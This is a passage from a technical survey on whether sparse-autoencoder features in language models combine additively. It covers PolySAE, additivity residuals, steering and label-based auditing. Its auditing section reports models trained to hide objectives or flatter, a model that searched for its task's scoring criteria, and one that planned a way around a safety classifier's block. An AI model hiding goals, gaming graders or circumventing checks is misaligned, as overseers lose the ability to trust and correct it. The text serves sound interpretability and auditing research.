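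The model's own representations were closer to additive than this suggests. Stein and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the examples with a given label, such as "red" or "sphere". They then scored how well a weighted sum of an example's matches to two concepts predicted whether it belonged to their combination, with 1 being a perfect score.

| Source of the concept vectors | Coloured shapes | Birds | True and false statements |
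|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over labelled examples | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| PCA | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Compositional concept extraction | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Random vectors | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

When concept vectors were computed by averaging labelled examples from the shapes data, colour vectors were roughly at right angles to shape vectors, but not to each other. Stein and colleagues designed compositional concept extraction to reproduce this pattern. The method searches for a few directions in which the data form clear clusters and treats each cluster as a concept. One search might find the colours. The method then removes those directions from the data and searches again, perhaps finding the shapes.

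The method makes concepts from different searches sit at right angles, so those angles are not evidence about the model. It also did no better than PCA on the bird pictures. The labelled averages are more informative because they show that a method can find good vectors for single concepts and still miss an additive structure in the model.

### Adding products of features

Sums cannot give a combination any content of its own. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, use the example of Starbucks, whose meaning is more than "star" plus "coffee". An ordinary autoencoder has to learn a separate latent for the company or make do with the two parts. PolySAE keeps the ordinary encoder but adds products of latents to the decoder:

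rebuilt activation = constant + Σ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼzₖcᵢⱼₖ

Each z is the activation of a latent, and each a is that latent's direction. The vector bᵢⱼ is an extra direction for a pair of latents, and cᵢⱼₖ is one for a triple. Training sets the weights λ₂ and λ₃, and if both are zero, the model is an ordinary autoencoder. A product of activations is zero unless all its latents are active, so for activations between 0 and 1, the pair term works like a fuzzy AND that multiplies its inputs.

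With 16,384 latents there are about 134 million pairs, far too many to learn a separate direction for each. PolySAE builds the extra directions by combining a shared set, typically of 64, which adds about 3% to the size of an autoencoder for GPT-2 Small.

Koromilas and colleagues argue that a sum cannot distinguish Starbucks from a text that merely mentions stars and coffee. The product cannot distinguish them either if both latents are equally active in the two cases, because it depends only on those activations. It gives the decoder a new direction for the pair, but identifying the company would require information beyond the two activations.

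The main practical gain was in probing, which tests how well latents identify a known category, such as a text's language or topic. Using the single best latent, PolySAE scored an average of about 8 points higher on a 100-point scale. The gain was over 10 points for GPT-2 Small but only about 3 for Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the four models.

This advantage shrinks when the classifier can use five latents. Adding the reported improvements to the single-latent scores gives PolySAE an average lead of between 5 and 6 points. For one of the three types of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, the ordinary version leads by 7 points. PolySAE seems to concentrate information about a category in fewer latents, which is useful but is not evidence that the model multiplies features.

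### Do the products describe the model?

If the model's activations contained large contributions from pairs of features, a decoder with pair terms should reconstruct them more accurately. PolySAE has such a decoder, but it did not reconstruct them more accurately overall. Its error was lower than the matching ordinary autoencoder's in only 3 of 12 comparisons and higher in 7.

Koromilas and colleagues also compared the strength of each learned pair term with how often the two latents were active together. The correlation was 0.06, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of latents in an ordinary autoencoder. They infer that the pair terms capture composition instead of frequency. But covariance measures how latents vary together, so it was bound to follow these counts fairly closely. The correlation of 0.06 does rule out that the pair terms merely copy frequencies, but meaningless terms could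 also have a correlation near zero.

The examples are more encouraging. Latents for "surgery" and "trans" have a strong pair term, as do latents for "genetic" and "mod" in "genetically modified". GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 pairs for how well their interaction matched the concept suggested by the two parts, and it scored 12% of them above 0.9 out of 1. Scoring random pairs would show how much of this result arises because it is easy to find a link between two words.

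Koromilas and colleagues also tried to change GPT-2's output by adding the sum of two latents' directions, such as those for "Canada" and "oil", to the model's activations while it completed sentences about a controversial pipeline. The model named Keystone XL with PolySAE's directions and the Trans Mountain pipeline with an ordinary autoencoder's directions. PolySAE's directions raised the target word in the model's ranking, compared with no intervention, in 71% of 324 combinations of prompt and concept.

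This is evidence that the directions affect the output, but it does not test the pair terms, because the added vector was the plain sum aᵢ + aⱼ, without bᵢⱼ. If adding "Canada" and "oil" is enough to produce "Keystone", later layers may be combining them. To test the pair terms, researchers would have to add bᵢⱼ as well and check whether it has an effect that the sum lacks.

### Is a peeled apple still red?

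Answers and internal features need separate tests because a model can lose latents for "shovel" and still answer every question about yellow shovels correctly. It can also answer correctly about a combination without representing the relevant property on the noun.

Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?*, tested answers. Their data set has 12,315 examples of a phrase with a property, labelled by type:

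- 8,201 component properties, which carry over from one of the parts, such as "red" for an apple on a toothpick
- 2,501 emergent properties, which belong only to the combination, such as "unstable" for an apple on a toothpick or "white" for a peeled apple
- 1,613 cancelled properties, which the combination loses, such as "crisp" for a rotten apple

In one task, a model had to name an emergent or cancelled property of a phrase. GPT-4o then rated how strongly the property applied to the phrase and to each part. The emergence score is the rating for the phrase minus the higher of the two ratings for the parts, or zero if the difference is negative. If "unstable" gets 80 for an apple on a toothpick, 10 for an apple and 20 for a toothpick, the score is 60. The cancellation score is the same subtraction in reverse.

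With simple prompts, six models from 2024 scored between 40 and 44 on emergence, where a phrase has a property that neither of its parts has. People scored 49. The models often named a property that one part already had, such as "delicious" for the apple on a toothpick. On cancellation, where a phrase lacks a property that one of its parts has, people scored 59 and the models scored between 50 and 68, with OpenAI's o1 the highest.

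The human lead in emergence is less certain than it looks, because the human score uses the best result from the one to three students who answered each test sheet. When Song and colleagues took the best of five answers from each model, four of the six models scored between 55 and 61. The models could evidently produce emergent properties, but not reliably on the first attempt.

These results suggest that the models' answers drop some properties and add others when words are combined, as Hampton found in people. They do not show where in the network the changes occur. A model might stop representing "red" on the word "apple" after reading "peeled", or keep it there and correct for it just before answering.

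### Quantum structure in language models?

A much stronger conclusion from answers alone comes from the research programme behind the quantum models of human concepts. Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini for good examples of "The Animal Acts". In each of four tests, the model chose among four sentences made from two animals and two sounds:

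| Animals | Sounds | Sentences that count +1 | Sentences that count −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, bear | Growls, whinnies | Horse growls, bear whinnies | Horse whinnies, bear growls |
| Horse, bear | Snorts, meows | Horse snorts, bear meows | Horse meows, bear snorts |
| Tiger, cat | Growls, whinnies | Tiger growls, cat whinnies | Tiger whinnies, cat growls |
| Tiger, cat | Snorts, meows | Tiger snorts, cat meows | Tiger meows, cat snorts |

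Aerts and colleagues added the average results of the last three tests and subtracted the average from the first. If the choice of animal never depended on which sounds were on offer, and the choice of sound never depended on which animals were, the total would lie between −2 and 2. This limit is a form of Bell's inequality, which certain quantum systems violate. In an earlier study, the answers of 81 people gave a total of 2.42. ChatGPT's answers over 81 runs gave 2.25 or 3.09, depending on the prompt, and Gemini's gave 2.12 or 4. Aerts and colleagues take this as evidence that human and artificial cognition have converged on a quantum-like organisation of meaning.

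Ordinary knowledge of animals is enough to explain the result. Horses whinny, bears growl, horses snort, tigers growl and cats meow. Anyone who always picks the most natural sentence scores −1 in the top test and +1 in the others, for a total of 4, and a lookup table of animals and their sounds could do the same.

The choice of animal also depends on the sounds. With one prompt, ChatGPT chose the tiger over the cat 62% of the time when the sounds were growling and whinnying, but only 15% of the time when they were snorting and meowing.

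Sienicki (2026) objects that the procedure is not a Bell test, because each prompt presents the whole set of options and can change the model's internal state. In a closer imitation, separate copies of the model would each answer one half of the question, with the options chosen at random. Sienicki also notes that quantum theory allows a total of at most about 2.83, so a value of 4 cannot indicate stronger quantum entanglement. The safer interpretation is that the answers depend heavily on context.

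Aerts and colleagues also report that word frequencies in stories written by the two models follow a curve from quantum statistics. They define a word's "energy" by its frequency rank, and Sienicki shows that this definition can make the curve almost the same as Zipf's law, in which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Neither result identifies a quantum mechanism or shows how a model combines features internally.

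### Lost latents and dropped attributes

The lost latents only loosely resemble the attributes that people drop when they combine concepts. People drop only the few attributes that clash with the other concept, but in the adjective experiment, adding a harmless word like "yellow" often removed a third or a half of a noun's latents. Nobody has shown that the missing latents represent attributes that would be false of, for example, a yellow shovel.

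A test of the resemblance would need adjectives that change different attributes. "Peeled" should remove "red" from "apple", while "washed" should keep it, and a neutral word such as "particular" would show how much changes just because another word is present. Researchers could train classifiers to detect "red", "white" and "crisp" in the model's activations, so that the result would not depend on which latents an autoencoder learned. The adjective has to come before the noun because these models process text from left to right, so in "apple on a toothpick", the activation on "apple" cannot reflect the toothpick.

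If "peeled" weakened the "red" feature and strengthened the "white" feature on the word "apple", while "washed" and "particular" did neither, the model would be changing attributes selectively, as people do. Researchers could then restore the "red" feature and see whether the model starts to describe the peeled apple as red. If its answers stayed the same, the change on the noun would not be producing them.

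## Do the effects of features on a model's output add up?

Restoring "red" on a peeled apple would test the effect of one feature, but not the effect of changing several features together. A sparse autoencoder's decoder adds its latents' contributions, but later layers do not treat that sum linearly. For example, most language models rescale an activation to a standard length before each layer processes it. Suppose an activation is the sum of two contributions at right angles, with lengths 3 and 4, so its total length is 5. Rescaling the total to length 1 shrinks the first contribution to length 0.6. Without the second contribution, the first would have length 1 after rescaling, so the first latent's influence depends on the second.

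Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a limit on such interactions between one component and the rest of the model. The interaction is at most the size of the change in the component, times the size of the change in the rest of the model, times the curvature of the later computation. Halving both changes therefore reduces the limit to a quarter.

Their measurements on GPT-2 Small show how large the mismatch can be. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They measured the difference between the logits of the two names (a logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next word). Replacing the outputs of the 26 attention heads known to handle this task with outputs from another prompt lowered the difference by 4.75. Replacing those of the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44.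 If the effects added up, replacing the outputs of all 144 heads would lower the difference by 6.19, but it lowered it by 3.68.

Part of this mismatch arises because heads in earlier layers affect the input to heads in later ones. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers removed an attention layer in the middle of a model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) traces such compensation to later neurons that already counteract a signal in the intact model. Removing the signal also removes their counteracting effect, so the neurons appear to be repairing the loss.

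### Removing latents in combination

Ma and colleagues avoid this complication by changing latents at only one layer and one position in the text. For each prompt, they subtract the contributions of a random subset of the 16 most active latents from the activation. They leave the rest of the activation unchanged, including whatever the autoencoder fails to capture, and run the rest of the model. The result is a single number, such as the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one.

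Sixteen latents allow 65,536 combinations, of which they try 384 per prompt. They use 256 of these to fit a sum with 17 numbers, a constant and one effect for each latent that is still present. They test the sum on the other 128. The additivity residual is the share of variation that the sum leaves unexplained:

residual = average squared error of the sum / variance of the output

A residual of 0 means the single effects predict every combination exactly, and a residual of 1 means they predict no better than the average output does.

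### What logical rules would leave

We can interpret values in between by comparing them with what a logical rule would produce. Suppose we keep or remove each of two latents, x and y, with probability one half, and the output is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. The four equally likely outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with an average of 1/4. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, which is 1/4 − 1/16 = 3/16.

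In any sum c + ax + by, the outputs for "both" and "neither" together equal the outputs for "only x" and "only y" together, since both pairs add up to 2c + a + b. For AND, the first pair adds up to 1 and the second to 0. The sum's errors in the four cases have to account for this gap of 1. Their squares are smallest in total if each case takes an equal share, an error of 1/4, so the average squared error cannot be below 1/16. The sum −1/4 + x/2 + y/2 achieves this:

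| x | y | AND | Best sum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The residual is 1/16 divided by 3/16, or 1/3.

OR has the same variance and a gap of the same size in the opposite direction, so it also leaves 1/3 of the variance unexplained. Exclusive OR, which is true when exactly one latent is present, has a gap of 2 and a variance of 1/4. Its best sum is the constant 1/2, which has a squared error of 1/4 in all four cases, so it leaves all of the variance unexplained.

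The same approach works for rules with three latents. It uses the Fourier expansion of Boolean functions, which *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) introduces with the two-out-of-three rule. The last column below shows what remains when the fitted sum can also include a term for each pair of latents.

| Rule | Residual, single effects | Residual, with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0 | 0 |
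| AND of two | 1/3 | 0 |
| OR of two | 1/3 | 0 |
| Exclusive OR of two | 1 | 0 |
| At least two of three | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| AND of three | 4/7 | 1/7 |

The residual does not distinguish AND from OR, because squaring the errors removes their sign. It also differs little between AND and the two-out-of-three rule, a simple prototype with a threshold. An experimenter can distinguish AND from OR by removing one input and then both. Removing one input eliminates the whole effect under AND, but under OR the effect remains until both are gone. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this difference to check how they had sorted connections between parts of GPT-2 Small into AND, OR and additive types. The additive connections contributed most to the output.

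### How large the residuals are

Ma and colleagues measured a positive residual in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour that they tested. That is hardly surprising for a nonlinear network, and the sizes are more informative. These are the medians over 1,000 prompts at one fairly late layer of each main model:

| Behaviour | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
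| Making a verb agree with its subject | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| Choosing a gendered pronoun | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.082 |
| Recalling a fact | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Naming who receives something | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.042 |
| Comparing numbers | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.056 |

Single effects therefore explain 92% to 98% of the variation here. They would explain only 67% if the output were an AND of two of these latents, as in networks that researchers built to compute ANDs in superposition.

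But the residual can be small even when some latents combine as a perfect AND. Suppose 14 latents each add 1 to the output, and the remaining two together add 1 only if both are present. The residual is then 0.017. More generally, if a certain share of the variation comes from separate AND pairs and the rest from a plain sum, the residual is a third of that share. A residual of 0.05 is therefore consistent with such pairs producing 15% of the variation. The results are evidence against strong interaction as the main way these latents affect the output, whether it resembles AND or the emergent properties of human concept combinations, but weaker or rarer interactions remain possible.

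The residuals also depend on the layer. At the earliest layers tested in the three main models, they were between 0.11 and 0.32. They usually fell towards the end of the network, where less computation remains that could make the combined effect differ from the sum, though in Llama they often rose again near the last layer tested. The intervention is also drastic, since it removes on average half of the 16 strongest latents. When Ma and colleagues subtracted only half of each contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings, as expected from the limit on interactions.

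### Latents compared with rotated directions

If later layers were almost linear, any way of dividing up the activation would give a small residual, and the result would reveal little about the latents. Ma and colleagues therefore replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures that span the same space and have the same total. With three latents, for example, each mixture could be two thirds of each of two contributions minus a third of the third.

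The learned latents had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, the medians were 0.022 for the latents and 0.120 for the mixtures. The gap was sometimes tiny, as in number comparison in Mistral, where the medians were 0.065 and 0.066.

Removing a random subset of mixtures changes the activation by the same squared amount, on average, as removing a random subset of latents, so the size of the change cannot explain the gap. The gap might instead arise because removing mixtures puts the model in unnatural states. Keeping only one piece from the example leaves minus a third of a latent, which may never occur in normal use. The comparison shows that latents are better units for this kind of removal than random mixtures, which are a fairly weak standard of comparison.

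### Adding pairs

Ma and colleagues then added a term for each of the 120 pairs of latents. These terms describe effects on the output, unlike PolySAE's pair terms, which are part of a decoder. They ranked the 128 test combinations by predicted output and by actual output, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which they call rank fidelity. Adding the pair terms raised the average rank fidelity across the 18 settings from 0.978 to 0.996.

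The improvement appeared in every setting, and replacing the pairs with 120 randomly chosen triples always worked less well. The interactions are therefore real, but the plain sum already ranked the combinations almost correctly. When the sum was used to pick the combination with the highest output, the pick fell short on average by 2.7% of the range between the highest and lowest outputs, compared with 0.5% when pairs were included.

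The equation that fitted Hampton's average ratings of combined concepts also has an effect for each part plus a term for their product. This resemblance is not evidence that the model uses prototypes, because many kinds of computation are approximately a sum with small corrections, and this experiment does not measure typicality.

### A new sum for every prompt

The effects are fitted separately for each prompt, so a latent could raise the output by 2 on one prompt and lower it by 1 on the next, with both residuals still zero. Hoang and colleagues found that a single latent's effects usually spread over several directions in the output rather than one fixed direction. The sum of two latents' effects on one prompt may therefore differ from their sum on another.

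The calculation never uses the latents' labels either. If an interpreter had swapped the labels "blue" and "water", every residual would be the same.

Earlier layers may also have combined features logically before the layer under test. They could compute "blue AND water" and store the answer as a single latent, whose effect then adds to those of the others. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, examined combinations of inputs instead of latents. They masked every combination of nine or ten parts of an input, such as words or patches of a picture, and fitted the outputs with a weighted sum of ANDs and ORs. The 100 strongest of the 1,024 or 2,048 possible terms explained 99.7% of the variation. A model's outputs can therefore fit a short list of logical terms over parts of the input while also being close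 to a plain sum over latents.

### Why steering is less additive

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding directions to its activations. Ma and colleagues tested steering with 16 latents from *CorrSteer* (2025), which selects latents whose activity while the model writes correlates with success on a task. They added 1,024 combinations of the latents' directions to Llama 3.1 8B and measured its accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions.

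Single effects left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and rank fidelity was only 0.587. Adding pairs reduced the unexplained share to 39% and raised rank fidelity to 0.779. Results varied widely between subjects. In engineering, summing single effects already gave a rank fidelity of 0.87. In chemistry, adding pairs raised it from 0.32 to 0.71, but in law it fell from 0.51 to 0.42, probably because the larger model fitted noise in the data.

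Ma and colleagues do not isolate a cause for the larger residual, but the steering test differs from the removal test in several ways. It adds directions at fixed strengths instead of removing contributions that the model produced. It also adds the 16 directions at 16 different layers, so the later ones act on activations that the earlier ones have changed. The number of directions may also matter. In a smaller sample, the residual was 0.26 with 6 directions and 0.78 with 16, though it did not rise steadily in between.

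Accuracy also has a threshold, because the model's answer is whichever option has the highest logit. Suppose the right answer's logit is 1.5 below the highest, and each of two directions raises it by 1. Their effects on the logit add up exactly, so the residual is 0. But the model answers correctly only with both directions, so its accuracy follows an AND, with a residual of 1/3. Repeating the analysis with the logit of the right answer would show how much of the interaction comes from scoring by accuracy.

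Other steering experiments found that effects do not simply add up. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), applying two steering vectors at once weakened the intended traits by at least 15%, and one trait often dominated the other. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports that some single latents worked better than all the selected latents together. If the effects simply added up, this could happen only if some of the other latents made the result worse.

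*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports the most striking interaction, among three latents in Qwen3-1.7B labelled as philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Subtracting any one of these directions left the model able to write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre. Subtracting all three sometimes produced text with the form of a recipe but meaningless codes in place of the content. These codes appeared in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with none of 360 for five other sets of three latents at the same strength. Subtracting three directions is a larger change than subtracting one, but subtracting the philosophy direction alone at double strength, to match the size of the joint change, produced the codes in only 1 of 90 outputs. The size of the interaction is uncertain because there were so few cases, but the effects of subtracting each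 direction alone did not suggest that the three together mattered for recipes.

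## What does non-classical composition mean for audits that rely on concept labels?

An auditor who tested the philosophy, disclaimer and wonder latents one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered for recipes. Auditors look for behaviour that a model's developers didn't intend or don't know about, and they increasingly use labelled latents to find it. They usually know how each labelled latent behaves by itself, but the behaviour they are looking for often involves several concepts at once. If those concepts combine non-classically, meaning not by Boolean rules, a label that is accurate for a latent by itself can be misleading when several latents are active.

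### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit known errors in reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. Because the successful teams could combine several methods, the result does not show how much concept labels contributed.

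In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. They gave an AI investigator one extra tool at a time and allowed it ten guesses about the behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts, raised this to between 52% and 58%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any type of model.

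How the autoencoder tool selected its evidence may be part of the reason. It listed the 50 strongest latents at each token of 50 general prompts, then discarded positions where the latents did not share a theme, because these probably reflected noise. Such a filter could also discard evidence of a hidden behaviour that joins unrelated concepts, say cookery and a political cause. Sheshadri and colleagues give more general reasons why tools failed to help: the investigator underused them, could not separate evidence from noise, or did not turn the evidence into a hypothesis.

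Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, had more success by searching only for what was unusual about a model. They trained a shared dictionary of latents on four language models and used it to reconstruct the activations of a fifth, which had a planted objective such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. They then trained another autoencoder on what the dictionary failed to reconstruct. In all six runs, this autoencoder's top-ranked latent matched the planted objective, and an intervention reduced the planted behaviour to zero. An ordinary autoencoder did not recover the objective in the one model where they made the comparison. But each objective was a single narrow topic, which is the easiest kind to capture with one latent and one label.

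### Tracking labels during training

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes using labelled latents to monitor a model during training. An automated pipeline compared pairs of contrasting texts to find latents for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. It then sampled training transcripts, recorded each latent's highest activation in each transcript, and flagged the transcript if that activation was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. Another model sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed those where the latent was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying clusters.

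In one flagged transcript, a latent labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched its file system for the criteria used to score its task. The label helped reviewers find behaviour worth knowing about. But a top-1% rule also flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each latent. If an auditor tracked 100 independent latents, about 63% of ordinary transcripts would have at least one flag, so the result depends heavily on how the flags are then filtered.

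Anthropic used autoencoder latents alongside other tools in its February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In a June 2026 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's interpretability researchers wrote that studying transcripts this way is still "unwieldy". Even a short transcript can produce thousands of latent activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. The researchers therefore tried averaging the model's activations over each conversation turn before applying an autoencoder. If 50 latents are active per token, a 500-token turn gives 25,000 latent activations to read, while averaging leaves about 50.

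### Removing a forbidden concept

Labels can also help an auditor check whether a classifier relies on something it should ignore. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Marks and others on a classifier that predicts people's professions from text. In the training data, gender predicted profession perfectly, as it would if every nurse were a woman and every professor a man. On a balanced test set, the classifier's lowest accuracy for any group was 24% when it used activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and 18% when it used those from Gemma 2 2B.

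The researchers identified the latents that influenced the classifier, and a person removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession, which were 55 of 67 in Pythia and 43 of 46 in Gemma. Accuracy for the worst group rose to 76% in Pythia and 50% in Gemma. Removing the same number of random latents had almost no effect. Retraining the classifier after the removal raised accuracy to 89% and 93%, so the activations still contained the information about professions.

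Human judgments about individual latents clearly helped here. But only the balanced test set could show whether the edit had worked, because it contained the combinations missing from the training data, such as male nurses.

### Four inferences from labels

In all these uses, auditors draw conclusions from labels. Those conclusions would be safe if the labels were accurate and the concepts combined logically. The table shows how four common inferences can fail.

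| Inference | Additive combination | Interaction | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label is inactive, so the concept is absent | Evidence against the concept keeps the total below the threshold | The other concept switches the latent off | Other active features push the reading down |
| Two labels are active, so their conjunction is present | The sum does not record whether both apply to the same thing | The combination means something different from its parts | One of the labels is a false reading |
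| "A AND NOT B" excludes every B | A very strong A outweighs B | B counts against some kinds of A but not others | An unrelated feature lifts the total back over the threshold |
| A label that works on simple inputs works in combinations | The added concepts shift the total | The added concepts change what the latent responds to or does | Errors grow as more features become active |

The best example of a missing label comes from the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic wanted to measure "grader awareness", the model's internal representation that something will score its work. Two methods found it in the training environments where it was most expected. One measured activations along a direction computed from contrasting prompts, and the other used a model trained to describe activations in words. Sparse autoencoders did not find it. Anthropic suggests that either the autoencoders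 lacked the relevant latents or its procedure for interpreting them was inadequate. It suggests that either failure is probably related to grader awareness being "a complex, compositional concept".

In one transcript from Claude Mythos Preview, the written descriptions of the model's activations referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens, but Anthropic found no latent for grader awareness. An auditor with only the latents' labels would have concluded that the concept was absent. Absorption can also keep a general latent inactive when a more specific one is active. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Bal on artificial data with known features, in which some latents stayed inactive whenever a feature was present, even though their directions matched it.

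Two active labels can also suggest a conjunction that isn't there. In another Mythos Preview transcript, a safety classifier blocked one of the model's actions, and the model planned a different way to achieve the same result. Latents for policy violation and for secrecy were active as it wrote the plan. Written descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it treated the plan as legitimate, although the two labels together could be read as "knowingly hiding a violation". Anthropic concluded that the latents reflected the model circumventing a check, not judging that doing so was wrong. The labels alone were compatible with both readings, and the written descriptions don't settle the matter because they can contain invented details.

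Discarding position adds to this problem. If a pipeline keeps only each latent's highest activation in a transcript, two latents can both have high values even though one peaked at the start and the other at the end. Averaging over a turn also discards position. An auditor who wants evidence that two concepts apply to the same thing needs to check at least that the latents were active in the same place, though even this doesn't show who did what to whom.

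Errors are harder to notice when a label includes an exclusion. For example, an auditor might use a latent labelled "drug dose AND NOT animals" to count a model's answers about human medicine. The latent might actually add the strength of "drug dose", subtract half the strength of "animals", and activate when the result is above 0.4. A passing mention of a dog's tablets, with strengths of 0.6 for "drug dose" and 1 for "animals", gives 0.1, so the latent stays off and the exclusion seems to work. But a full table of doses for dogs, with a strength of 1 for both, gives 0.5, so the latent activates and the auditor counts the table as human medicine.

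Even a careful check of a label on simple inputs may not carry over to short phrases, because a single adjective can switch off many of a noun's latents. The test inputs may also be too typical. Kopf and colleagues test labels on generated pictures that they describe as prototypical of each label. In four image networks, these pictures activated the output units slightly more than real photographs of the same things did. A label can therefore pass a test on typical pictures and still fail on unusual examples or mixtures.

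### An alarm that depends on two latents

A made-up example shows how much these failures can matter. An auditor worries that a sales assistant flatters customers while pressing them to buy. The auditor has one latent for flattery and one for sales pressure, and sets an alarm for conversations in which both are active. In separate tests, each latent was active in 70% of the cases where its concept was present.

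If the two latents miss cases independently, both are active in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the conversations that combine flattery with sales pressure. But the combination may lower each latent's rate, just as adding an adjective lowers the rate of a noun's latent. If each is active in only 40% of the combined cases, the alarm detects 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of them.

| Rule for the alarm | Each latent active in 70% of combined cases | Each latent active in 40% of combined cases |
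|---|---|---|
| Both active, independent misses | 49% | 16% |
| Both active, any relation between the misses | 40% to 70% | 0% to 40% |
| At least one active, independent misses | 91% | 64% |

Independence is also an assumption, and the middle row shows what is possible without it. If the latents tend to miss the same conversations, detection is higher than 49% at individual rates of 70%, and higher than 16% at individual rates of 40%. But the best case at 40% only equals the worst case at 70%, so the drop in individual rates reduces detection more here than any uncertainty about how the misses are related.

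Sounding the alarm when either latent is active detects more cases but also gives more false alarms. If each latent is active in 1% of harmless conversations, again independently, then in a million such conversations, requiring both gives about 100 false alarms and accepting either gives about 19,900. The 70% figure is not enough for the auditor to choose between these rules, because it describes each concept separately. Fifty conversations known to contain both concepts would be enough to tell the two scenarios apart, since the stricter alarm should detect about 25 of them in one scenario and about 8 in the other.

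### Labels that predicted a change in behaviour

Imperfect labels can still be used to make correct predictions. Mu and Andreas used their formulas to design "copy-paste" adversarial examples, which are inputs edited by hand to change a network's answer. They studied the layer just before the output, where the weight between a unit and a class shows how much the unit contributes to that class. They picked units whose formulas contained an irrelevant or surprising concept, then edited pictures to match those formulas.

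One of the main contributors to the class "swimming hole" was a unit that responded to non-blue water. When Mu and Andreas turned the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, the prediction changed to "grotto". Another unit contributed to "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room".

The method also worked on sentences. In the language network, the "nobody" unit counted towards "contradiction". Given the premise that three women prepare a meal in a kitchen, the network correctly classified "The ladies are cooking" as following from it. When Mu and Andreas changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network classified it as a contradiction, although the premise doesn't settle whether it is true.

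These examples were chosen, so they don't show how often the method succeeds. If the pasted picture was too small, the prediction usually didn't change. The igloo example worked quite reliably at different sizes and positions, but pasting a street to produce "fire escape" was less reliable.

The swimming hole example also shows that a correct prediction reveals little about the mechanism. Turning water blue affects many units, so the changed answer does not prove that this unit caused it. The same edit changed the predictions of several other networks trained on the same pictures, which Mu and Andreas take as a sign of bias in the training data. The igloo edit did not work across networks, so it probably exploited a quirk of the one they had studied. In both cases they used the label to choose the edit, but the label did not have to be an exact logical description. They could have chosen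 the same edit if blueness only lowered the unit's activation by some amount.

### Probes for the combined concept

An auditor who already knows which combination matters can skip the concept labels and train a probe to detect that combination directly in the activations. Shi and colleagues review a comparison by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues in which five methods trained on small sets of labelled examples detected 500 named concepts in two Gemma 2 models better than autoencoder latents did. Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers built on latents under conditions that might favour them, such as scarce or mislabelled data, but ordinary logistic regression on the activations still did better on average.

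Both comparisons used concepts that someone had specified in advance, so they do not measure an autoencoder's main advantage, which is suggesting concepts nobody had thought to look for.

Anthropic's work on grader awareness gives some evidence for targeting a combination directly. Anthropic computed three directions by contrasting a plain statement that the assistant is writing code with more specific statements: that it would be graded, that it was exploiting the model judging it, or that it was using a style that exploits that judge. Steering against these directions made Claude Mythos 5 less likely to present its work in certain ways, such as announcing that it had followed the user's instructions. It also lowered the reward the model received, and the direction from the most specific statement lowered it most. This is only one comparison of three directions, but the result fits the idea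 that the specific combination matters more than being graded in general.

Suppose a probe is trained to detect flattery combined with sales pressure. If the positive examples contain both and the negative ones contain neither, a probe that detects only flattery will score perfectly. The negative examples must also include flattery without sales pressure and sales pressure without flattery. Even with these examples, very strong flattery could make up for missing sales pressure, because most probes are weighted sums with a threshold. A probe therefore needs the same tests as a pair of labels.

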